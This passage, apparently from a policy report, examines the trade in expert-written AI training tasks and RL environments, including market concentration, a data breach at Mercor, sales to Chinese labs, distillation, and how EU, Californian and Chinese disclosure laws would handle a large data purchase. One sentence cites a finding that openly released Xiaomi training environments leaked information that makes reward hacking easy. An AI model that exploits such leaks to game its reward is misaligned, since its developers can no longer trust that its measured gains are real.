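The 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example would need 6 × 10^18 FLOP of training compute to imitate the demonstrations once. Practising on the surgeons' tasks, with 64 long attempts at each, would take 6.4 × 10^22 FLOP, more than 10,000 times as much.

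Each unit measures something real, but a company can inflate or shrink the count without changing what a model learns. Tokens measure length, so a wordy expert counts for more than a concise one. A task count gives a surgeon's case the same weight as an automatically generated exercise. According to Kourabi and Patel, for example, DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from the code-sharing site GitHub. Software can do much of that extraction. In a public project they describe, an automated procedure turned 450,000 proposed code changes into 21,336 usable tasks, with a model writing the installation instructions.

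Items can also be faulty or empty. Huxiu reports that in the worst Chinese orders, vendors label the first 5% of items carefully and pad out the other 95%, which would make a count of items 20 times too high. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the environments openly released by the Chinese company Xiaomi leaked information through the project's version history, which makes reward hacking easy.

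Expert hours are the closest measure of what is scarce, but timesheets can be unreliable, as they were for the retail specialist who let chatbots do part of her work. Prices depend on the terms of sale as well as the data. Kourabi and Patel note that a developer buys a copied website once and reuses it for later models, so a $20,000 purchase could contribute to several models but appear in only one year's accounts.

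Developers can measure data more directly by training with and without it. According to Huxiu, Chinese buyers now test each vendor's data this way and permanently drop vendors whose data doesn't help. This measures the data's effect, which is what a regulator ultimately cares about, but the result applies only to one combination of data, model and test. Mercor reported that 1,928 tasks raised an open Alibaba model, Qwen3.5, from 16.1% to 27.3% on 480 separate tasks, a gain of 11.2 percentage points, counting only first attempts. Surge's 1,000 tasks raised a different model, GLM 4.6, by 11.4 points on a different test, so the results don't show that a Surge task is twice as useful as a Mercor task.

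Sastry and colleagues' rating of "medium" for how easily data can be counted therefore seems about right, or slightly generous. A regulator could require developers to report hours, items and prices by field, and ask about large changes. But developers could easily avoid a legal threshold of, say, 50,000 tasks by combining small tasks into longer ones.

### Do four companies control the market?

Dagher attributes the four US companies' market share of more than 75% only to "one industry count". The article doesn't name the count, the companies or the year, or say whether the market includes ordinary labelling and work that developers do in-house. Readers therefore can't trace the estimate to its source and can only compare it with other figures.

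If vendors earn $7 billion a year, as Depue estimates, 75% would be $5.25 billion. Mercor's June revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year, and Kourabi and Patel put Surge's annualised revenue at close to $1 billion in January. Two other companies would have to earn about $2.25 billion between them to make up the rest. That is possible, especially if Surge has grown since January, but these figures don't confirm it because they come from different months and vendors' sales to one another inflate the total.

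The ranking also changes quickly. Scale earned more than $1.4 billion in 2024, by Kourabi and Patel's figures, but several labs mostly stopped using it after Meta's investment because they didn't want Meta to see what data they were ordering. AfterQuery, a newcomer, was worth $300 million when it announced a funding round in April 2026 and $3.2 billion by September, according to TMTPost's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？* ("Who writes, sells and grades the questions for AI models?"). In January, Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments. Almost all were at an early stage, with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers.

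Anthropic has encouraged this variety. It is often a new vendor's first customer and sometimes advises on how to build environments. Kourabi and Patel think the company wants many competing suppliers so that prices fall.

Other pressures also favour large vendors. Dagher argues that labs order data, test their models, find gaps and order again, and that years of this have given the leading vendors knowledge that a customer can't easily replace. Vendors are also buying one another. Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor acquired a training start-up that its own chief executive had backed.

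Even if the 75% figure is accurate, the market is much less concentrated than the one for AI chips, which Nvidia dominates. It is also much easier to enter. A small team of engineers and doctors can start selling medical tasks within months, while a competitor to ASML would need years and an enormous amount of specialised equipment. Tracking buyers may work better than tracking sellers, since a handful of model makers provide most of Mercor's revenue, but it would again miss smaller customers.

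### What exclusive contracts can protect

Developers believe that some data can be kept from rivals, at least for a while. According to Kourabi and Patel, most of the environment companies they list sell under exclusive contracts, and a buyer would have no reason to pay four to five times the ordinary price for exclusivity if rivals were likely to have a copy within weeks.

The price also tempts vendors to secretly resell environments they have sold as exclusive. Suppose an environment costs $1 million with exclusive rights and $200,000 to $250,000 without them. A dishonest vendor could earn the lower price on each secret copy, at almost no cost. The main deterrent is the risk of losing a customer who pays millions of dollars a year. That works best on vendors who expect to stay in business, and many of the newer ones may not.

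An honest vendor can still pass on much of what it has learned. Roko's Basilisk's *The $500M Side Door*, a newsletter article about Forbes' reporting, describes vendors that develop methods on custom projects for OpenAI or Anthropic and then use them to build standard datasets for several buyers. Those buyers skip months of trial and error, even though no file has leaked. Employees also take this knowledge with them when they change jobs. Forbes' *The AI Talent Wars Have Hit Data Labeling* (2026) reports that a Mercor recruiter offered to "move fast" with an "extremely aggressive offer" to staff at micro1, a rival.

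ARI (2025) adds that a foreign competitor could invest in an American vendor to get its datasets or its customers' trade secrets. According to the news site Sixth Tone, China's internet giants have guarded against leaks by keeping sensitive labelling in inland centres that they own or tightly control. The site compares such data to a plan of a company's future research. These precautions suggest that containment is possible but expensive, and easier for a company that doesn't share its vendors with competitors.

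### The Mercor breach

On 30 March 2026, the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen 4 terabytes of data from Mercor. Kannegieter writes in the ChinaTalk article *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that the data allegedly included candidates' profiles, video interviews with experts, source code and other proprietary information. The reported asking price for a non-exclusive copy was $1 million, less than the $1.5 million or more that Mercor was paying its contractors each day at the time.

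Meta paused its contracts within days, reportedly because the theft might have exposed how AI labs develop their models. This is still unclear, and Kannegieter stresses that outsiders don't know how much of the stolen material was training data or secret methods and how much was information about the experts.

The 4 terabytes stolen from Mercor might contain nearly everything experts had written for its customers or almost none of it. At about 4 bytes per token, the 10,000 long demonstrations in the earlier example would fill only 200 megabytes, so 4 terabytes could hold 20,000 datasets of that size. It could also hold about 4,000 hours of video at a gigabyte an hour, and Mercor records a lot of interviews.

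The low price is also ambiguous. It may mean that the files contained little of use to an AI developer, or that thieves have to sell cheaply when they plan to sell many copies and buyers can't check the contents first. Kannegieter thinks the breach matters mainly because it showed that such thefts are possible. If they become common, developers may spend less on data that competitors can get for almost nothing.

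### Sales to Chinese developers

Chinese labs can usually buy American expert data, so they don't need to steal it. Forbes reported in August that the six largest labs spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling companies. Two entrepreneurs in the data-labelling business gave Forbes the figure and said it came from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, who had estimated the size of the market. The figure is second-hand, and it comes from an industry with an interest in looking large. It covers data labelling in general, and EconoTimes notes that Forbes gave no separate figure for RL environments.

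Sales by Mercor and AfterQuery account for only part of the total. Roko's Basilisk reports that Mercor got about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese labs. That quarter's revenue was probably around $350 million, so the Chinese share would be about $7 million, or $28 million a year. AfterQuery earns at least $50 million a year from Chinese customers. Together that is roughly $80 million a year, which would leave more than $400 million for Surge, Turing and other vendors.

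Huxiu's figures also suggest a lower total, with China's whole budget for core, high-end data at no more than 2 billion yuan, or less than $300 million. Both estimates could be right if Huxiu's figure leaves out foreign purchases, or if the $500 million includes a lot of simpler labelling, in which case the trade in expert tasks and environments would be considerably smaller than $500 million.

Mercor's chief executive has since confirmed that the company has Chinese customers but says they bring in less than 1% of revenue, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, a Russian summary of a December Forbes article. That doesn't necessarily contradict the 2% figure, which covered a single quarter. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year, partly to win Chinese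 developers as customers. Scale, by contrast, walked away from a ByteDance deal in 2024 on national security grounds.

Even $500 million would be only about 7% of Depue's estimate for all vendors. This is compatible with the finding in *Global data empires* (Wu, Muldoon and Xia, 2025) that China and the United States largely rely on separate systems for labelling data. But a small share of sales can matter if it includes the best material. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge sold environments to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these "played a huge part" in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. They give no measurements to support this. Mercor's result with Qwen3.5 does show that an American vendor's tasks can improve a Chinese model, at least on similar tasks.

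The subject of the data matters more for safety than the amount spent on it. Tencent requested data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI at a conference in Seoul this summer, Roko's Basilisk reports. ChinaTalk warned that training environments for cybersecurity or biology could have dangerous uses, but its investigation didn't establish that vendors had sold any to Chinese labs.

### Leakage through finished models

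A developer that keeps every task and rubric secret can still lose part of their value through distillation, because customers see answers from a model trained on them. Reuters found that distillation of American models has spread in China from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs*, 2026). Its report draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and government records. In one early project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from o1 to prepare training examples for an Alibaba model.

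Distillation isn't illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. In July, China's commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

The importance of distillation is disputed. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and said that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed. Reuters notes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

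Distillation copies some kinds of expert data better than others. A model's good answer about a drug interaction can serve as a demonstration for another model, but it doesn't include the rubric used to distinguish it from a dangerous answer, or the simulated hospital in which the first model practised. A developer that copies such answers can imitate the first model, but would still need its own tasks and graders to improve on it. Environments and rubrics are therefore somewhat easier to protect than demonstrations.

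If vendors stopped selling data to Chinese labs, those labs could also turn more to distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Dagher cites the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which found that Chinese labs collect American models' outputs because China's own data industry is immature.

### Protect the data or the chips?

Dagher and Kannegieter both think that expert data is essential to progress and gives American companies an advantage they could lose. Dagher concludes that the United States should restrict sales of this data as it restricts sales of chips. Kannegieter argues that if competitors can steal data and distil models, access to compute becomes "an even more important long-term differentiator", so export controls on chips become more urgent. He also wants the government to help data vendors with security.

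A recent case supports Dagher's point that chips leak too. Popa (2026), in *US charges man with smuggling $300mn of AI servers to China*, reports that prosecutors accuse a Californian of sending servers through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. But a single stolen dataset can be copied for every lab in the country, whereas a smuggled server provides only one server's worth of computation to whoever has it.

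A vendor's continuing service is harder to steal than a file, because a thief gets only the data produced for past orders. That data can still be valuable to a lab that is behind, because tasks that have become too easy for the strongest models may be at the right level for the lab's own models.

Whether leaky data makes chip controls more or less effective depends largely on whether data can replace compute. The illustrative CES formula from earlier shows why. Suppose chip controls halve a lab's compute, either when its data is at the starting level or after it has obtained ten times as much:

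| Fall in capability when compute halves | Complements (r = −1) | Substitutes (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Data at the starting level | 33% | 27% |
| Ten times the data | 48% | 14% |

Kannegieter's conclusion holds if data and compute are complements. A lab with plenty of data is then limited mainly by compute, so losing chips hurts it more. If they are substitutes, extra data partly offsets the loss of chips. Data leaks then weaken chip controls, which strengthens the case for restricting data.

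Even if data and compute are complements, restricting data could work well against a lab that has more compute than it can use productively. Dagher calls high-quality data the scarcest ingredient in AI training. Kourabi and Patel estimate that Alibaba's Qwen team used only about 5% as much compute for post-training as for pre-training. This fits Dagher's view, because a shortage of good tasks would hold reinforcement learning back, but the team might also have lacked chips or started later.

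The case for restricting data also depends on how quickly Chinese vendors could replace American ones. Dagher quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who visited most of the leading Chinese labs this spring and found "almost no data industry" comparable to the American one. By November, Huxiu was describing Chinese data companies less than a year old and valued at $2 billion to $2.5 billion. It also described padding and subcontracting that make their quality doubtful. Vendors in other countries could fill some of the gap too. Palazzolo writes about Appen, an Australian company, in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders*.

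A lab could test Dagher's case directly by training separate copies of one model on American environments, Chinese environments and distilled answers, with equal compute, and having independent experts evaluate them. If the American environments gave much larger gains, and extra compute couldn't make up the difference, restricting their sale would probably slow Chinese developers. Dagher's case would also be stronger if Chinese models fell behind in professional work after American vendors withdrew, while Chinese developers' access to chips stayed the same.

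Kannegieter's case would be stronger if there were signs that expert data spreads whatever governments do. For example, the exclusivity premium might shrink because buyers no longer expected exclusivity to last, or material from the Mercor breach might turn up in other companies' training sets. It would also help to know whether, among labs with similar data, those with more compute still build better models. On 16 November, the US government announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips, while sales of expert data remained legal. If Chinese AI progress slows over the next year even though those sales and distillation continue, that would support Kannegieter's case, provided the new limits reduce the number of chips Chinese labs can use.

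## What existing disclosure laws reveal about training data

ChinaTalk's reporters had to work out from leaked data and interviews which vendors sold to which labs. Lawmakers can instead require developers to report what they trained on. The EU requires developers to publish an account of their training data and to give regulators a more detailed one on request. California requires a public account, and China lets regulators demand an explanation of the data.

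### The EU's public summary

Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 of the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Open models are not exempt. Developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage from pre-training to fine-tuning, so in principle it includes commissioned data. A developer that keeps training a model must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data would materially change it.

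How much the developer has to publish depends on where the data came from:

| Source | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets (over 3% of the public data of that type) | Names and links |
| Websites it crawled | Crawler names, dates, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
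| Other private datasets from third parties | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| User data | Whether it used any, and from which products |
| AI-made data | The model that generated it, if that model is on the market |
| Anything else, including commissioned human work | A narrative description |

A large developer may have to list thousands of websites that anyone could have crawled, but can describe all the data it commissioned from experts in a few sentences. The template's last category mentions datasets that people labelled for the developer and "human generated data through reinforcement learning". The template doesn't require developers to disclose the number of experts, their fields, the vendors or the cost.

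The European Commission says it asks for little information about licensed data because the rightsholders are parties to the contracts. A newspaper that licensed its archive, for example, already knows about the deal. This makes sense if the summary is meant to help copyright holders, but so little information doesn't help anyone trying to work out why one model is better than another.

The size figures are too coarse to help either. For text, the developer ticks one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle box spans a ten-thousandfold range. The figure combines all sources, and the developer doesn't have to disclose how much comes from each.

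EU rules require companies to report more about AI-generated training data than about human-written data. A company that uses a model to write practice tasks probably has to name that model and, under the European Commission's guidelines, include the compute used to generate the tasks in its FLOP count. Neither requirement applies if the company pays surgeons to write the tasks instead.

### What EU regulators can request

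A second, more promising duty comes from *Annex XI* of the EU AI Act, which lists the technical documentation that a developer must keep and give to regulators on request. The documentation must cover the data's type and origin, the number of data points, their scope and main characteristics, and how the developer obtained, selected and cleaned them. These details are required "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", which leaves room to argue about how much the developer of a smaller model must document.

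The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers may choose to sign, turns the annex into a form. These are the entries that matter most here:

| Entry | Detail | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the data | Tick boxes, such as web crawling, private third-party datasets or user data | AI Office, national authorities, companies building on the model |
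| How the developer obtained and selected it | About 300 words, including the "methods and resources used to annotate data" | AI Office and national authorities |
| Scope and characteristics | About 200 words, including fields such as healthcare or law | AI Office and national authorities |
| Number of data points | Two significant figures for the AI Office, one for national authorities | AI Office and national authorities |
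| Training compute | Two significant figures for the AI Office, order of magnitude for national authorities | AI Office and national authorities |

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The entry on annotation comes closest to a question about expert labour. A developer could use it to report hours, fields and vendors, but could also write only that "third-party specialists" had labelled some of the data, and that answer might be acceptable.

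Regulators receive the form only on request. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, and it can cover only the entries strictly necessary for the task. Officials must keep the answers confidential. Signatories to the European Commission's code keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after a model's release, so after an accident, an investigator could check what the developer had recorded at the time.

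A large exemption also applies to developers who release a model under a suitable free and open-source licence. They don't have to keep this documentation for regulators unless the model has systemic risk. They must still publish the summary, which is less informative than the documentation.

### California's AB 2013

AB 2013, California's law on training data, has applied since 1 January 2026. It applies much more broadly than SB 53 because it has no threshold for compute or company size. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), it covers people and organisations that build generative AI for public use or substantially modify it, including by fine-tuning. They must post documentation on their websites before each release or substantial update. The law covers systems released since January 2022, including free ones.

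The statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, asks for a "high-level summary" that addresses twelve topics. Several bear on commissioned data:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose
- the number of data points, which the developer may give in general ranges
- the types of data points, or the types of labels if the data has labels
- whether the developer purchased or licensed the datasets
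- whether it used synthetic data generation

The other topics include copyright, personal information, cleaning and the dates of collection and first use. As written, this list is better than the EU's public template, particularly because it covers purchases. But the developer can answer for all its datasets together rather than separately for each one.

As introduced in January 2024, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) would have required developers to describe "each dataset", including its source or owner and whether they had bought it, licensed it or found it in the public domain. A developer would have had to give a large order of expert tasks its own entry. Under the final wording, the developer can include that order in a sentence about data from third parties without identifying it.

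AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own. Popular AI cites a committee analysis that named California's Unfair Competition Law as a likely means of enforcement, and the state's Justice Department has asked for money from that law's fund to monitor compliance.

### What OpenAI and xAI have published

According to Popular AI, OpenAI's California disclosure divides the data for all its systems into broad groups: public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It adds that collection began around 2018. xAI's disclosure also uses broad groups, including public internet data and third-party material.

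A reader of OpenAI's summary learns that people helped to train its models and that partners supplied some of the data, neither of which was in much doubt. ForkLog's report of OpenAI's $1 billion data budget was far more informative. A single disclosure for all of a company's systems also can't show what changed between one model and the next, which an outsider would need to know to connect data with a jump in ability.

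This disclosure gives little detail, but OpenAI has not necessarily broken the law. The statute requires a high-level summary, and no court has yet issued a final ruling on how general that summary can be.

### Annotation rules in China, and the frontier laws

China regulates data annotation itself. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require developers who use human annotation to write clear and specific rules for it, check samples for accuracy and train the annotators. Regulators who inspect a service can require the provider to explain the source, size and type of its training data, as well as its annotation rules. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 adds security requirements for annotation tools, rules, staff and checking.

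The reference to annotation rules matters because those rules resemble rubrics. An official who read the instructions given to a team of doctors would learn a good deal about what the developer wanted its model to do, more than from any token count. Chinese officials may not use the power this way. The Measures mainly address lawful sources, accuracy and politically acceptable output. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and developers don't have to publish any of these explanations.

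Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires developers to describe their training data. SB 53 requires reports on a model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must also report on catastrophic risk. The final RAISE Act follows California's approach closely. Neither law would cover a developer whose training compute is below 10^26 operations.

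### A $200 million purchase under each law

A hypothetical developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens of text, using 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. It then buys 200,000 laboratory biology tasks with graders from one vendor at $1,000 each. The total is $200 million, about a third of what all of Mercor's customers paid in the first half of 2026. With 64 attempts at each task and 500,000 tokens per attempt, training on these tasks takes another 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

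The total is 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, three-quarters of the EU's main threshold, so the developer has no automatic duty to notify the Commission or assess systemic risks. But the total is well above the 10^23 FLOP that the European Commission treats as a sign of a general-purpose model, so the developer still has to meet the public summary and documentation requirements. In this example, the developer also offers the model to the public in California and China.

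| Law and audience | The purchase | Its size | Its subject | Its vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU summary (public) | Probably, in general terms | No | Perhaps | No |
| EU documentation (AI Office, on request) | Yes, in general terms | Not separately | Probably | Not necessarily |
| AB 2013 (public) | That it bought or licensed some data | Only within a range | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| SB 53 and RAISE | No | No | No | No |
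| China's Measures (regulators, on request) | Yes | Number of items, if asked | Yes, if asked | Probably, if asked |

None of these laws expressly asks for the price, so nobody would necessarily learn of the $200 million.

How much a developer discloses about purchased tasks in the EU's public summary depends largely on which category it puts them in. Tasks written to the developer's order seem to belong under "other sources", which requires a narrative description. If the vendor wrote them for several customers, they might count as a private third-party dataset, which requires a general description of its content. If the vendor owns the copyright and licenses the tasks to the developer, they could go under licensed data, where the developer only answers "yes" and ticks "text". The European Commission tells developers to pick the most relevant category when more than one fits. A developer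 could presumably write its contract with the vendor so that the tasks fit the category it prefers.

The simulated laboratory in which the model is trained may not appear in the disclosure, because the template defines a dataset as a "pre-packaged collection of data" and a developer could argue that a simulation is software rather than a dataset.

The purchase barely changes the developer's token count. If each task contains 5,000 tokens of instructions and rubric, the whole order adds 1 billion tokens, raising the total from 4 trillion to 4.001 trillion. The confidential form gives the total to two significant figures, so it shows 4.0 × 10^12 with or without the order.

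A careful official at the AI Office might still notice that the model used more compute than its training text accounts for, because the form also gives the number of parameters and the total FLOP. At six operations per parameter per token, one pass through the text would take 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP for this model, but the developer would report 7.5 × 10^24. About two-thirds of the compute must have gone to something else, and large-scale practice would be an obvious guess. The official could then ask who wrote the tasks. This works only if the developer leaves the model's own attempts out of its token count, and if somebody asks for the form at all.

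AB 2013 requires developers to disclose the "sources or owners" of their datasets, but if the contract transfers ownership of the tasks, the developer could name itself instead of the vendor. The law also requires the number of data points. The same dataset could be counted as 200,000 tasks or 1 billion tokens, and the developer may include either count in a range covering all the data it used.

Small changes to the developer's plan would reduce disclosure further. For example, if it released the model under a qualifying open-source licence, the EU documentation duty would no longer apply, because the model is below the systemic-risk threshold and the Commission hasn't designated it.

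Suppose the company instead skips pre-training. It takes another company's 100-billion-parameter model, trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and spends the $200 million on 200,000 written demonstrations of 5,000 tokens each. Training on them once takes 6 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.015% of the original compute. The EU treats a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original compute, so this company would owe neither the summary nor the documentation. California's AB 2013 would still apply if the fine-tuning materially changed what the model could do, though it requires less information than the EU's confidential form.

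### Laws written for other purposes

Lawmakers mostly had other aims for these laws, so it would be unfair to call them failures on this evidence. The European Commission lists the interests behind its training-data summary as copyright, data protection, non-discrimination and cultural diversity, research, and fair competition. The template's question about removing illegal content expressly excludes the selection of data "to increase the capability of the model". Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin sponsored AB 2013 so that consumers could judge and compare AI products, according to *AB 2013* (2024), a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie.

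Existing disclosure documents were drafted for people such as illustrators who want to know whether a model was trained on their drawings, and who need the names of websites and datasets. The same documents could also help a regulator find out whether a model has had unusual training in virology, but they would have to give the number of tasks, their subject and perhaps a sample.

In California, the law's consumer purpose also affects whether it survives. xAI sued the state on 29 December 2025, arguing that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels it to speak, and is too vague. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement on 4 March 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains his reasoning. He held that a law forcing a company to inform the public directly would normally face strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional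 test, but he applied a milder one because the summaries probably count as commercial speech, meaning information that helps people choose between products.

If that reasoning holds, a state that ordered developers to publish their data for safety reasons might find the order harder to defend, because it couldn't rely as easily on consumers' interests. Bernal distinguished reports sent only to a government from the disclosures AB 2013 requires.

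xAI has not lost yet. Bernal wrote that it had shown a "distinct possibility of prevailing", in a passage quoted by MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but not a likelihood. The company appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where California's power to demand information would end. Popular AI found no decision as of 28 November. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, the lower court has paused its own proceedings, and developers still have to comply in the meantime.

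### The trade-secret objection

xAI's complaint calls AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and says that training datasets are valuable "precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). On appeal, the company added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect for their own models.

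California replies that it wants only general descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a single secret it would have to reveal. Bernal largely agreed. He accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but said xAI had written about the industry in general. It hadn't alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by an advocacy group that supports the law, argues that much of what xAI wants to protect is personal data, commercial information and copyrighted work that it got from other people.

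That reply is persuasive for web pages but much less so for commissioned data. Nobody else had the 200,000 biology tasks before the developer ordered them. If its public summary gave their number and subject, competitors would learn where it was investing and could order something similar. Labs pay a premium for exclusive environments, which suggests that they take this advantage seriously. xAI's argument is therefore strongest for the data that a regulator interested in capability would most want to know about.

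The secret can still be narrower than developers claim. Vendors advertise for experts by field, and many vendors work for several labs, so competitors can often guess what subjects the data covers. Knowing that a company bought biology tasks also doesn't give a competitor the tasks themselves. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which summarises a brief the institute filed in support of the law, argues that big AI companies have become gatekeepers of information about how their systems work, and that disclosure doesn't appear to burden xAI's speech unduly.

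xAI's own conduct makes the argument harder to assess. The day after suing, it posted a high-level disclosure that by its own account revealed no trade secrets. If that document satisfies AB 2013, the law has taken nothing from xAI, but it has also told the public very little. If California can demand more, xAI's objection becomes a serious one. The state declined to rule out enforcement against the company, which is partly why Bernal let the case go ahead.

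The EU's confidential documentation avoids most of this conflict because competitors never see it. A developer might reasonably worry that officials will leak the file or that hackers will steal it, as they stole Mercor's data. But a file noting that the developer obtained 200,000 laboratory biology tasks from a named vendor would be worth far less to a thief than the tasks themselves. Trade secrecy is therefore a good reason to keep such a record out of a public summary, but a weak reason to leave it off the EU's confidential form.

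## Proposals for reporting, auditing and controlling data

Under current law, the invented developer could buy $200 million worth of laboratory biology tasks without having to tell anyone the price. Researchers, AI companies and national security writers have suggested ways to reveal such purchases or stop some of them. Because their concerns differ, each proposal should be judged by the same questions: whether a regulator would have learned of the purchase, what the rule would cost small developers and researchers, how companies would adapt, and whether the rule serves safety or national competition.

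### Reports and customer checks

*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) proposes that governments require dataset reports from developers and data vendors, and that vendors check who their customers are. Banks already do such "know your customer" checks when they open accounts. Sastry and colleagues describe similar measures for compute, in which cloud providers identify their customers and report large training jobs to a regulator. The compute measures would be fairly easy to run, because a few cloud companies own most of the data centres outside China that can train large models. The data measures would probably be harder to run, because data vendors are more numerous and come and go faster.

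A working system for data might look like this, though the details are only one possible design:

1. Before accepting an order above $1 million, the vendor establishes who the customer is, who owns it and what the data is for.
2. Every quarter, the vendor reports each such order to the regulator, with the field, the number of items, the expert hours and the price.
3. The developer reports the same figures for everything it bought or produced in-house, and names the models it trained on the data.
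4. The regulator compares the two sets of reports and asks about any gaps.

Tax offices catch undeclared income in much the same way, by comparing employers' wage reports with workers' tax returns. The vendor's report alone would have revealed the biology order, and a developer that left it out of its own report would have had a $200 million gap to explain. Since the reports go only to the regulator, the trade-secret objection is weak.

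The customer check is weaker than the report because a vendor can look up who owns a company but not what the company intends to do. A buyer could describe virology tasks as material for a teaching assistant. Still, the vendor knows what it is selling because its own experts write the tasks, whereas a cloud provider may not know what its customers train on the chips they rent.

The paperwork would fall mainly on vendors. Many have fewer than 20 employees, but they also have very few customers, so it should be manageable. Small developers would mostly stay below the $1 million floor. The floor would also miss some orders of high-quality data, because 1,000 excellent tasks can cost as little as $200,000. A lower floor for biology and cybersecurity would catch more of those orders.

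Companies could split orders among several vendors, buy abroad, or hire the experts themselves. Labs are already moving work in-house, where only the third step would reveal it. The regulator would then have no vendor's report to compare with the developer's, so it would need inspections or insiders to catch a false report.

### A legal trigger that counts expert work

Reports would inform a regulator without giving the developer any safety duties. To impose those duties, the law would need a trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger of $1 billion in research and development spending includes spending on data, but a $200 million data order wouldn't reach it alone. A trigger based on expert work is so far only a possibility, and lawmakers would have little guidance on where to set it. Gupta and colleagues point out that policy documents referring to "large" amounts of training data don't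 specify a number of data points.

Suppose the rule covered any model above 10^25 FLOP, and any model above 10^23 FLOP on which the developer had used more than a million expert hours. It would cover the invented developer, whose 200,000 tasks took 1.6 million hours at eight hours each. If experts earn $45 to $90 an hour and vendors keep a third of the price, a million hours would cost about $68 million to $135 million. A million hours is also 1 to 2% of what the whole vendor workforce supplies in a year, by the estimate given earlier, so few companies could reach the threshold.

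A lower threshold could apply to dangerous subjects, perhaps 50,000 hours for biology or cybersecurity, much as the revoked US order set a lower compute threshold for biological sequences. For comparison, Dagher describes a test suite for which Mercor had 256 professionals spend five to ten days each building simulated firms, or about 10,000 to 20,000 hours in total at eight hours a day.

An order of 1,000 tasks takes about 8,000 hours and would still fall below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 5,000 hours would cover it, but would also cover a university group in which three people spend a year annotating experiments. The floor of 10^23 FLOP would exempt many such groups, as well as hospitals whose radiologists label scans for a small image model.

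The compute used to train any model the developer starts from has to count toward that floor. Otherwise the company that bought 200,000 demonstrations to fine-tune someone else's model would fall below it, because its own training took only 6 × 10^20 FLOP.

Spending is easier to audit than hours, but it is a worse guide to capability. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors would exceed almost any spending threshold without making a model better. Hours, however, are easier to manipulate. If a model drafted each of the 200,000 biology tasks and an expert approved each draft in ten minutes, the total would fall to about 33,000 hours, below even the special threshold for biology. Whether that developer should fall below the threshold depends on how good the AI-written tasks are, which the equal-compute experiment described earlier would test.

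An hours trigger does share one advantage with a compute trigger, in that it can work before training. A developer has to order the tasks before a model can practise on them, so requiring developers to notify the regulator when they sign the contract could give months of warning.

### Evaluators inside the company

The other way to find out about data is to have someone inspect it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on frontier AI companies to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. He said these evaluators should help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models (quoted in full in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) then made embedded evaluators one of five principles for a possible law, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing,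 speed limits on self-improving AI, and pacing the frontier.

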